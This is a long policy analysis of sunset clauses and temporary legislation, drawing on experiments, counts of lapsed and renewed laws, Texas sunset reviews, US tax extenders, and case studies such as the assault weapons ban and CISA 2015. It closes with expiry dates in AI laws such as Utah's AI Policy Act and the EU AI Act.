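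Other studies have found different results. A 1998 meta-analysis cited by Karagözoğlu and Kocher found that in most studies time pressure made bargainers concede more. Alberti and colleagues (2017) found that longer horizons led to more disagreement, because people conceded less. The results depend on the incentives and on how many issues the parties have to settle, so they don't support a general rule about how much time legislators need before a law expires.

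The experiments also resemble only some renewals. In the salary experiment both sides lost everything if they failed to agree, as with a law that nobody wants to expire. Legislators who prefer what would follow expiry can simply wait. The students were also dividing a fixed sum, so they had no evidence to weigh and no better policy to discover. Two legislators who compromise an hour before a law expires may not have reconsidered whether the law works.

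### What a renewal experiment would need

None of these experiments asked people whether to renew an expiring law, and none concerned AI rules. They make it plausible that existing rules have an unearned advantage and that talks near a deadline can fail, but they cannot show whether an expiry date makes people judge a rule on its merits.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Participants would play legislators and receive a rule already in force and new evidence that it was either sound or outdated. If they did nothing, the rule would continue for half of them and expire for the other half. The experimenters would compare how often sound and outdated rules survived in each group.

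Suppose that with an expiry date, 60 percent of outdated rules and 65 percent of sound ones survived. An outdated rule would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to lapse as a sound one, so the date would mostly end rules at random. If 90 percent of sound rules survived instead, an outdated rule would be four times as likely to lapse, which would be good evidence that people were reconsidering the rules.

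Even this test would leave out much of what happens to a law over five years, such as firms adapting to it, lobbyists organizing around it and other business filling the legislature's calendar. Recruiting real state legislators, as Underhill and Ayres suggest for their own study, would help only a little to account for the full calendar.

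## Counts of temporary laws: how many pass, lapse and are renewed

Several researchers and public bodies have counted how many temporary laws lapsed or were renewed. But it is much easier to check whether a law stayed in force past its expiry date than to find out whether anyone reconsidered it.

### Whether a sunset clause helps a bill pass

Simply comparing how often bills pass with and without sunset clauses would be a misleading test of whether the clauses help, because sponsors choose which bills get one. A sponsor may add an end date as a concession when a bill is in trouble, which makes the clauses look less effective than they are. Routine renewals that would pass anyway often have end dates too, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

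Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tried to avoid this problem using bills from the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008). They used the number of children each legislator had, on the assumption that it influences whether legislators use sunset clauses but doesn't otherwise affect whether their bills pass. If legislators with more children use the clauses at a different rate, and their bills also pass at a different rate, the clauses should explain the difference in passage. They modeled the choice to include a clause and the bill's passage together, allowing unmeasured factors to affect both.

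They estimate that the average effect of a sunset clause is 60 percent across all bills and about 20 percent for the bills that actually had one. Effects in such models are normally changes in probability, so the first figure would mean 60 percentage points. That is hard to believe, since Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. The second figure is more plausible, and it describes bills as their sponsors wrote them.

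Both figures depend on the shaky assumption about children. Legislators with many children may also be older or more likely to belong to one party, and a sponsor's seniority and party affect a bill's chances. The study is fair evidence that sunset clauses helped bills pass in one Congress, but poor evidence of how much they helped.

*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that in Israel, government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. Urgent bills may both pass easily and have end dates, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the clause. But the records of parliamentary debates make a real effect more likely. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov told the journalist Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, that some members said openly they would oppose a law if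 it were permanent but would support it as a temporary one. Ministries that couldn't agree on a policy also compromised on a temporary law.

Underhill and Ayres found that sunset clauses brought no rise in average support among ordinary Americans, but a clause may still get a bill passed by winning over a few pivotal legislators or settling a dispute between two ministries.

### What happened to Israel's temporary laws

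*Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) examines how Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has used temporary laws since 1949. Experimentalist governance is the idea that a government should try a policy, measure the results and then revise it. Temporary laws look well suited to this.

Temporary laws became much more common in Israel. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), the author's summary for an Oxford law blog, puts their share of new laws at 3.49 percent in the first Knesset and 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. The share was 16 percent (100 of 625 laws) in the next Knesset, which sat from 2015 to 2019. During eight months of 2020, amid a pandemic and with a divided governing coalition, 50 of 74 new laws were temporary.

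Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired. Bar-Siman-Tov notes that this contradicts the common belief that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation", and suggests temporary laws may be a useful way to end policies.

A law can expire without anyone judging it a failure. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker of the Knesset stand in for the president while the president was abroad, because the country had not yet arranged for a deputy. Nobody had to evaluate that law before letting it lapse. A count of expired laws includes both laws like this and policies that legislators examined and dropped.

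The study found little evidence that temporary laws lead to evaluation and learning. Kotler Hadari describes a temporary rule that let security guards take their work guns home. The responsible minister had extended it repeatedly for five years without a vote in parliament, and campaigners said nobody had collected data on its effects. At a hearing in 2020, a supreme court judge asked the government's lawyer how long a temporary provision remains temporary.

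Even when parliament did vote on a renewal, members sometimes received the data on the morning of the debate. Bar-Siman-Tov also thinks the word "temporary" reassures members when they first pass a law, because they expect to vote on it again soon, and again when they renew it, because they feel an earlier vote has already approved it. Students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's drought experiment similarly stayed close to the previous commissioner's decision.

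Some powers granted for only a few weeks were later extended for much longer. In 2020 the Knesset let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days to fight the coronavirus, then extended the power into January 2021. It also let courts hold hearings for detainees by phone or video for a few weeks, then for another full year. Bar-Siman-Tov proposes that only parliament be able to extend temporary laws, and that each law include an evaluation clause stating which data officials must collect and how often they must report.

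### Expiring programs in the US Congress

Temporary laws have become more common in the United States since the 1960s. Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation*, argue that Congress uses them mainly to make itself review programs regularly, before problems turn into crises. Congress has time for only a small part of what its members want to do, and expiring programs get priority.

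They examined the bills that members of the House of Representatives introduced, the bills that the House passed, and roll-call votes. Recurring issues of this kind made up a substantial part of the agenda. This supports Gersen's point that an expiry date commits the time of a later Congress. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews, since a program can reach the House floor on schedule and pass with hardly any discussion.

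Adler and Wilkerson explain the priority by the reversion point, the policy that applies if a law is not renewed. For a temporary law, they write, this is "no policy at all", but many federal programs continue after the law expires.

A federal program often depends on three decisions by Congress. One law creates the program and usually has no end date. A second provision, called an authorization of appropriations, sets a recommended funding level, often for a fixed number of years. An annual appropriation then supplies the money. If the authorization expires, the law that created the program normally remains in force, and Congress can keep funding the program. House and Senate rules may restrict spending without a current authorization, but Congress has often waived them.

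The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) shows how often Congress keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire. The office, which gives Congress nonpartisan budget analysis, found 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began and matched 512 of them to $494 billion of funding for that year. The table compares these figures with those in the office's reports for fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

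| Fiscal year | Authorizations already expired | Number matched to that year's funding | Matched funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

In the 2024 report, 49 percent of the authorizations had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. Activities whose authorizations had expired more than ten years earlier received $320 billion of that year's funding. Just 24 laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion total.

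The Congressional Budget Office warns that the numbers are imprecise, because its analysts combine some authorizations and may count others twice. They also could not match 935 of the expired authorizations in 2026 to any funding. Some of those programs may have ended, while others may get money from a broader budget line, so we can't tell from the count what share of expiry dates ended a program. In at least 512 cases, funding continued after the expiry date.

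An expiry date has this weak effect because it applies only to advice about the budget. If an AI law set an expiry date only for an oversight office's authorized budget, the office could remain open for decades. To close the office, Congress would have to set an expiry date for the office itself or its powers.

### Sunset reviews in the states

American states have used expiry dates more systematically. In 1976 Colorado became the first to adopt sunset reviews, in which a state agency or licensing board is examined and then ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes how the practice spread and changed. Some states review every agency created by statute, some only the boards that license occupations, and others a selection of agencies. Reviews are usually four to twelve years apart.

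State auditors or legislative staff generally do the review. They interview board members, staff and people in the profession, and read financial audits, minutes and complaints. Then they recommend keeping the board as it is, keeping it with changes, merging it with another body, or letting it end.

#### How Texas does it

Texas has a permanent Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, to review agencies before they expire. Its *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over twelve years. Each agency first writes an evaluation of itself. The commission's staff then investigate and publish a report, and the commission holds a public hearing and votes on what to recommend. The legislature must pass a bill to keep the agency, typically for another twelve years. If it doesn't, the agency has up to a year to close.

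The reviewers first ask whether the state still needs the agency. Their other questions include whether it duplicates another agency's work, whether it could do its job with fewer restrictions on the public, and how it oversees any AI systems it uses.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7 percent of reviews) and another 54 (9 percent) whose work it moved elsewhere or which it merged with other bodies.

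Those percentages understate the risk to an agency that can be abolished, because they also cover agencies that can't be. Nine of the twelve bodies reviewed in 2024 and 2025 could not be abolished, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), so in effect they faced a review clause.

Ending an agency may also change little about what the state does. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. Maryland ended its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because there were too few electrologists to support a board. The state then gave the job of regulating them to a new committee under the nursing board.

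Reviews have changed many more agencies than they have abolished. The Sunset Advisory Commission reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. Its review of the Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018 and 2019 cut the kinds of licenses and permits from 75 to 36. The state's alcohol laws had stayed largely the same since 1935, so four decades of earlier sunset reviews had apparently done little to update them.

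#### How many boards the states ended

Baugus and Bose collected results from 11 states, mostly for years between 2005 and 2014. Of 505 reviews, 104 (21 percent) led the state to end a board or law. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews.

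They also looked more closely at 15 sunset reports, which they describe as a suggestive and unscientific sample. Five of the boards or laws survived without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations. Two ended, and the legislature put off its decision on the remaining one.

It is unclear whether the reviews save much money. The Texas commission estimates that the state has gained $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. A Nevada study put the return in Texas at $27 for every dollar, based on savings of about $784 million over 27 years. But Jonathan Waller's doctoral dissertation compared state budgets and found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. These findings can both be true, because the Texas savings come to about $29 million a year, which would be too little to show up in a comparison of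 whole state budgets.

#### Why some states stopped

By 2010 five states had repealed their sunset laws, and Florida followed in 2011. Baugus and Bose suggest that early reviews may deal with the most obvious waste, leaving less for later ones to find. Each review still takes several hundred to several thousand hours of staff time. A Texas senator who had served twice on the state's sunset commission proposed abolishing it because he thought it was no longer useful.

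The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains instead that interest groups try to add their own proposals to sunset bills, and that some of these proposals make government larger. They can do this because the legislature would lose an agency it needs if the bill failed, an outcome nearly everyone dislikes. The foundation wants Texas to stop treating the bills as "must pass".

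If reviews end so few boards and cost so much, legislatures may want them for some other reason. Baugus and Bose consider whether politicians mainly want to look careful with public money, but they give more weight to legislative power, calling sunset laws "a key tool" for legislatures that face a dominant executive branch.

Their counts are consistent with this explanation, but also with the others. If the threat of abolition worked, agencies would change their behavior before the review and then survive it. In a table of boards abolished and renewed, those agencies would look the same as ones that nobody seriously examined.

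### Tax extenders

Congress renews some tax provisions so regularly that they are known as "tax extenders". Nearly all are tax cuts for particular activities. The Tax Policy Center reports that Congress renewed a tax credit for research spending 16 times after 1981, then made it permanent in 2015.

The Congressional Research Service's *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* (2022) observes that Congress often extends these provisions without systematic review. Congress usually puts all or nearly all of them into one bill. Legislators are less likely to consider each provision on its merits as the bundle gets larger.

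Congress let tax credits for ethanol fuel, which dated back to 1978, end after 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that the credits did not increase ethanol use, because another law already required fuel companies to use it. In 2000, when Congress created a temporary tax credit for investment in poor areas, it told the same office to audit the program and report back.

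Some renewals pass after the period they cover has ended. In February 2018, Congress renewed a group of tax breaks, but only through the end of 2017. The renewal could have affected what firms did in 2017 only if they had expected it and acted as though the tax breaks were still in force.

#### The provisions that lapsed when 2026 began

The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026) describes another group, which expired at the end of that year. The work opportunity tax credit paid employers up to $2,400 for most eligible hires from disadvantaged groups, such as people with criminal records or families on welfare. Film and theater producers lost a special rule for deducting their costs, and racetrack owners lost a faster write-off for grandstands and parking lots. One expired provision raised money, a tax of nine cents a barrel that funded oil spill cleanup.

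Few of those affected seem to have thought the lapse was final. Before the hiring credit lapsed, Malara (2025), in *Staffing Firms*, told employment agencies not to panic, because Congress had let it lapse before without abandoning it. Bloomberg Tax's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reported that legislators regularly let such provisions lapse for a year or more and then renew them retroactively, often with stock wording.

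Congress did not act quickly this time either. The final spending bills for 2026 left out the extenders, and BDO's *Legislative Roundup* noted that few other must-pass bills that year could carry them. Legis1 reported that Congress gave the Labor Department $17.5 million for states to administer the hiring credit, while the department told states not to certify any workers for it.

On October 30, ten months after the hiring credit lapsed, Congress had still not renewed it. More than 470 business organizations wrote to Congress that day to support a bill that would restore it from January 1, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2026). The bill would extend the credit through 2030, raise it from 40 to 50 percent of eligible wages and cover more workers.

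Employers who hired during those ten months had to guess whether they would receive the credit. If Congress passes the bill, some will receive money for hiring people they would have hired anyway. If it doesn't, employers who counted on the credit won't get it. The lapse has interrupted the policy, but Congress hasn't decided whether to end it.

### What "renewed" can mean

A count of renewals can include three quite different outcomes:

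- Legislators review the law properly and decide to keep it as it is.
- They extend it without a review.
- They extend it with changes.

Changes to a law at renewal don't prove that a review took place, because legislators may make them for other reasons. The larger hiring credit could reflect a judgment about what works or the influence of 470 business groups. Congress could also create a more generous subsidy by renewing an expired tax rule word for word. Under a 2025 tax law, owners can immediately deduct the full cost of many assets with a short enough write-off period. The Congressional Research Service notes that renewing the old seven-year rule for racetracks would now let owners deduct the full cost at once.

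The sources differ in how well they can separate these outcomes.

| Source | What it records | Whether it separates the three kinds of renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fagan and Bilgel | Whether bills with sunset clauses became law | No |
| Adler and Wilkerson | How much House business concerns recurring issues | No |
| Bar-Siman-Tov | Israeli temporary laws and the debates on them | Partly, through the debates |
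| Congressional Budget Office | Funding after an authorization has expired | No; it records money that continued without a renewal |
| Sunset Advisory Commission | Texas reviews, recommendations and final decisions | Yes, for individual agencies |
| Baugus and Bose | Boards and laws ended or renewed in 11 states | Only in their sample of 15 reports |
| Congressional Research Service | The history of federal tax provisions | Only for some provisions, such as the ethanol credits |

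Texas has the best records because the staff of its sunset commission publish their findings before the legislature decides, then update each report with what the legislature did. Readers can check whether a renewal followed the evidence. But the commission is reporting on its own work, and someone else would have to judge whether its recommendations were good.

The state totals can't settle this either. Suppose 40 percent of the 505 boards and laws in the 11 states, or 202 of them, were outdated. If all 104 that ended were outdated, the states removed about half of the outdated ones and no sound ones. If the states chose at random, they ended about 42 outdated ones and 62 sound ones. The share that ended is 21 percent in both cases.

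## Five laws that reached their expiry dates

The histories of five laws show some of how legislators decided whether to renew them, which totals of renewed and lapsed laws leave out. One law expired on its date and never came back, one became permanent, and legislators have repeatedly extended the other three.

| Outcome | Law | Original period | Later end dates | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
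| Ended | US assault weapons ban | Ten years, to September 2004 | None | No federal ban |
| Made permanent | Internet Tax Freedom Act | Three years, to October 2001 | 2003, 2007, 2014, then several short extensions | Permanent since February 2016 |
| Extended without a gap | US limit on spaceflight safety rules | Eight years, to December 2012 | 2015, 2023, several short extensions, then 2028 | Runs to January 1, 2028 |
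| Extended after two lapses | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Ten years, to September 2025 | January, September and December 2026 | Due to expire on December 11, 2026 |
| Lapsed, then restored in narrower form | EU exception for scanning messages | Three years, to August 2024 | April 2026, April 2028 | Runs to April 3, 2028 |

### Taxes on Internet access

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill, barred states and local governments from introducing taxes on Internet access for three years. It also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than other sales. Supporters feared that thousands of tax authorities could hold back a young industry. States that already taxed access could continue. The act also created a 19-member commission to propose a lasting policy before the ban expired.

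The commission's 2000 report made no formal recommendation on access taxes, because the act required a two-thirds majority and only a simple majority wanted a permanent ban. The temporary ban lapsed in October 2001 for about five weeks, until Congress extended it to November 2003. It then lapsed again for 13 months while senators argued over how much revenue the states would lose and which services counted as Internet access. In December 2004, Congress renewed the ban retroactively and extended it to November 2007. It also updated the definition of Internet access, because some states had been taxing broadband over telephone lines as a telephone service.

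In 2007 Congress extended the ban on taxing internet access by seven years. When that extension ran out, a group of senators tried to tie the next renewal to a bill that would have let states collect sales tax from online retailers. They mostly didn't object to the ban itself, but its expiry gave them bargaining power. Congress passed several short extensions in spending bills, then made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a customs enforcement bill. The few states that still taxed internet access had until mid-2020 to stop.

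Internet providers and technology companies had wanted this for years, and state and local governments had opposed it. By 2016, the original argument about a young industry clearly no longer applied. There was also little evidence that the ban helped. In 2006, a Government Accountability Office study ordered by Congress had found at most weak evidence that access taxes discouraged households from getting broadband.

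### Safety rules for passengers in space

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private space launches in the United States. A December 2004 law let it protect people on the ground but, for eight years, mostly barred it from writing rules to protect the people on board. Congress worried that rules written before companies had flown anyone would lock in the wrong designs. Passengers fly at their own risk, after the company has told them in writing what the risks are. To protect them during this "learning period", as the restriction became known, the FAA could act only against a design or practice that had already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident in flight.

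The companies took longer to start flying than Congress had expected. By early 2012 no American company had taken a paying passenger to space, so regulators had very little to learn from, and Congress extended the restriction to October 2015. Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight in October 2014, killing the copilot. A year later Congress extended the restriction again, to October 2023. The launch companies supported these extensions and argued that regulators could not learn which rules would work from a handful of flights.

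That argument was reasonable in 2012, but it had weakened by 2023, after three American companies had flown private passengers. The 2015 law had called for an independent review of whether the industry was ready for safety rules. The research organization RAND carried it out and in 2023 recommended letting the restriction expire on schedule. Congress instead passed several short extensions in spending and aviation bills, and in May 2024 set a new end date of January 1, 2028.

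Supporters of a federal pause on state AI laws have borrowed the phrase "learning period". One of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has cited both the spaceflight law and the Internet Tax Freedom Act as models. Both are good examples of Congress holding off regulation of a new industry, but poor examples of a pause that ends once people have learned enough. Congress made the tax ban permanent and extended the spaceflight pause against the advice of its own review.

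### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns. The law named some of the guns and identified others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or resell guns and magazines made before the ban. The House had approved the ban by only 216 votes to 214, and its supporters accepted a ten-year end date to help it pass.

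The law also ordered the Attorney General to study the ban's effects. The early results were inconclusive, so the criminologist Christopher Koper studied the question again in a 2004 report for the Justice Department. He found that criminals were using the banned guns less often, but he could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. He wrote that if Congress renewed the ban, its effects would probably be "small at best". He also warned that it was early to judge, because the exemption for existing stock had left millions of large magazines in circulation. Ten years may have been too short for the ban's full effects to appear.

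In polls, most Americans said they wanted to keep the ban, and police organizations and gun control groups also supported it. President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal but did little to get one. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to a bill that protected gun makers and dealers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate defeated it 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban ended on September 13, 2004.

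The next year Congress passed the protection for gun makers without the ban. A new ban failed in the Senate in 2013 by 60 votes to 40. The House passed another in 2022, by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not. Several states have their own bans.

The ban probably ended only because it had an expiry date. Its support was narrow in 1994, and its opponents had a good chance to repeal it after Republicans won both houses of Congress that November. The House voted for repeal in 1996, but the Senate never took up the bill, and President Clinton would have vetoed it. In 2004 a majority of senators still supported the ban, and without an expiry date, its opponents would have needed 60 Senate votes to repeal it.

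### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and each other about threats such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* reports that the main worry at the time was privacy, since shared data might include people's personal information. Congress set the act to expire after ten years.

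The act did well on privacy. Inspectors general found no cases of companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of it. GovCIO's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law* reports that another inspector general's review, completed shortly before the deadline, found that the government's cybersecurity agency had met the act's requirements. Members of both parties wanted to renew the act.

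The act lapsed anyway on October 1, 2025, because of a dispute that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible, had canceled a planned revision, and the committee approved nothing in time. House Republicans put a short renewal into a bill to fund the government, but according to Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week*, Democrats would not support the bill because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies. The government shut down the same day the act lapsed.

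The first gap lasted six weeks, until Congress reopened the government on November 12 and extended the act to January 30, 2026. The act lapsed again from January 31 to February 3 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The spending law that ended the second gap renewed the act to September 30. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. In September, another stopgap funding bill moved the end date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

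The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Paul, who wants it to include a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes two rival bills that would extend the act to 2035, both from the senior Democrat on the committee. The Trump administration's cyber officials have asked for a straightforward extension. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress in November to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill, which has become law every year for decades. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) notes that only the House version of the defense bill contains the renewal.

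The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) observed that companies kept sharing information during the first gap, although they had to reassess the legal risk. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. This loss is hard to measure because organizations that never start sharing leave no record.

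The act also needs updating. It does not mention AI, and Daniel would like it to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. He suggested a medium-term extension to give Congress time to update the act. Instead, each stopgap has left the 2015 text unchanged and postponed the expiry date by a few months.

### Scanning messages in the EU

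Several large online services scan users' messages for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find. In December 2020 a change in telecommunications law brought webmail and messaging under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. This left the scanning without a clear legal basis. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception that allowed services to scan voluntarily until August 2024. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was to propose a permanent law in the meantime.

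It did so in May 2022, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could not agree on it. In 2024 they extended the exception to April 3, 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

Parliament and the Council both wanted some kind of extension. Parliament first backed one to August 2027, by 458 votes to 103, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. But it also wanted to narrow the scanning and require a judge's approval, while the Council wanted the exception unchanged. Talks failed in March. Parliament rejected the extension on March 26 by 311 votes to 228, according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026), and the exception expired eight days later.

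The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Supporters of the exception had warned of a much worse outcome. *An uncertain path forward*, by the law firm Freshfields, cites the legal uncertainty of late 2020, when reports of abuse material from EU accounts fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks. Facebook had switched off some of its EU scanning then, so that fall is a poor guide to a lapse in which the largest services kept scanning.

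The Council then sent the exception back to Parliament for a second reading, where the Council's text would become law unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejected or amended it. On July 9 Parliament voted 314 to 276 for rejection, with 17 abstentions. That would have been enough under the rule that applied in March, but the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) confirms that it was not enough in July. De Brouwer and Macher, who oppose the scanning, point out in *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* that 112 members did not vote.

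An expiry date is supposed to make a law's supporters find the votes to keep it. In July the second-reading procedure put the burden of finding votes back on the opponents. They won one change, an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council of the EU accepted it on July 23, according to its *Outcome of the written procedure completed on 23 July 2026* (2026). *EU Failure to Protect Children Online*, by the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, dates the end of the gap to July 31.

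The exception now expires on April 3, 2028. The text adopted in July, set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), requires the Commission to report on whether the exception is proportionate, using error rates from the companies and conviction figures from governments. A similar report in 2023, on the first version of the exception, found too little data for a firm answer. The new report is due 18 months after the exception took effect, around the end of January 2028. That leaves about two months before expiry, while the last extension took seven months from proposal to adoption.

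### What went with each outcome

| Law | Who wanted renewal | Reversion point | Bill that carried the renewal | What reviews found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault weapons ban | Police and gun control groups | Legal sale of the guns and magazines | A gun industry bill, which failed | No clear effect on gun violence |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act | Internet and technology companies | States may tax access | Spending bills, then a customs bill | Weak evidence of a benefit |
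| Spaceflight limit | Launch companies | The FAA may write passenger safety rules | Aviation and spending bills | Industry ready for the limit to end |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Business groups, the administration, both parties | No special protection for sharing | Funding bills | Privacy rules kept |
| EU exception | Online services, child protection charities, the Council | No clear legal basis for scanning | None | Too little data in 2023 |

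Organized beneficiaries best explain which laws survived. Four of the laws relieve companies of taxes, safety rules, lawsuits or privacy law, and all four are still in force. The fifth, the assault weapons ban, restricted an industry, and the best organized people it affected wanted it gone. This difference would matter for AI, since a pause on state AI laws relieves developers of rules while a safety duty restricts them. With the same expiry date, the pause could be renewed as a formality, but the duty could be in serious danger of lapsing.

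Strong backing does not explain why some laws become permanent and others are renewed for only a few months at a time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has the support of business groups, the administration and members of both parties, yet since 2025 Congress has given it only short extensions.

The reversion point partly explains these outcomes. Opponents of the assault weapons ban liked what would follow it, so they only had to wait. Some members of the European Parliament likewise preferred confidential messages to scanning. In the simple model that places legislators on a line, a law that nearly everyone prefers to its reversion point should be safe. The cybersecurity act had that support and still lapsed twice, because one chairman wanted something on a different subject in return for renewal. The senators who wanted online sales taxes had used the Internet tax ban in the same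 way. The model covers only one issue, so it leaves out this kind of bargaining, in which an unpopular reversion point gives more leverage to anyone who can block renewal.

Congress passed most of the American extensions by attaching them to must-pass bills. An extension then depends on whether the larger bill passes, as it did when the government shut down in 2025. It also tends to get the same end date as the larger bill. The cybersecurity act's 2026 deadlines fell in January, September and December because government funding ran out then, not because anyone expected to know more about information sharing by those dates.

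New evidence explains little of what happened to these laws at their expiry dates. The tax ban became permanent despite lukewarm reviews, and Congress extended the spaceflight limit although reviews recommended ending it. The cybersecurity act had favorable reviews but received only a series of short-term extensions. Koper's findings do fit the end of the assault weapons ban, but the House never held a renewal vote in which members might have weighed them. The deadlines were more effective at forcing changes to the laws' text. Congress revised its definition of Internet access in 2004, and Parliament secured the exclusion of encrypted messages in 2026. Both changes followed a lapse and arose from a dispute over the law's scope.

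### Why these cases cannot give a rate

One of the five laws ended for good, but this does not mean that a fifth of all expiring laws do. These five are well known because people fought over them, and they are useful to compare partly because their outcomes differ, so rare outcomes may be overrepresented among them.

The share of these laws that lapsed also depends on whether temporary gaps count. It is 80 percent if they do, because four of the five lapsed at least once, and 20 percent if only final endings count. The 20 percent could soon change, because two of the laws now in force are due to expire in 2028 and another in December 2026. Even if the five had been a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 20 percent would run from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

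A set like this is most likely to omit laws that ended quietly. Israel's first temporary law, which dealt with a stand-in for the president, was one of these. No industry campaigned to save it, and no legislator held it up to win a concession on another issue.

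## Time limits in AI laws and bills

Most AI laws are too new to have reached an expiry date. Utah's AI Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to be repealed on May 1, 2025, but before then the legislature postponed the repeal to July 1, 2027.

### Utah's one-line renewal

The act set up a state office for AI policy and a "learning laboratory", where a company can try out an AI product under relaxed rules for up to twelve months while the office studies the results. The act was due to expire after one year, so a company that signed up in the fall of 2024 could not have finished a full trial before then. Legislators would have had to decide on renewal without the results.

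The renewal bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), gives the act two more years by replacing one date in a list of repeal dates for business laws. It contains no findings about the act's first year, so it gives no evidence on whether the extension was justified. It also does not change the act's text or order a review before 2027. In the same session, legislators revised Utah's separate rules on when businesses must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, so they had evidently been thinking about AI.

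The bill's effective date could also have put the renewal in doubt. The bill was to take effect on May 7, 2025, six days after the act's repeal date, unless two thirds of the members of each house voted for it, in which case it would take effect as soon as the governor approved it. With less support, the act would have expired first, and lawyers could have argued over whether changing the repeal date of a repealed act brings it back. The six-day gap looks accidental, since most of that year's new laws took effect on May 7.

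### Reviews, delays and "interim" rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has review clauses but no end date. The European Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It is required to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the act stays in force whatever the reports conclude.

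One power in the act does have a time limit, but it is renewed by default instead of expiring. For five years, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses without a new law. The power is then extended for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Because opponents have to find the votes to stop it, the power is in practice close to permanent, with a chance to reconsider it before the period ends.

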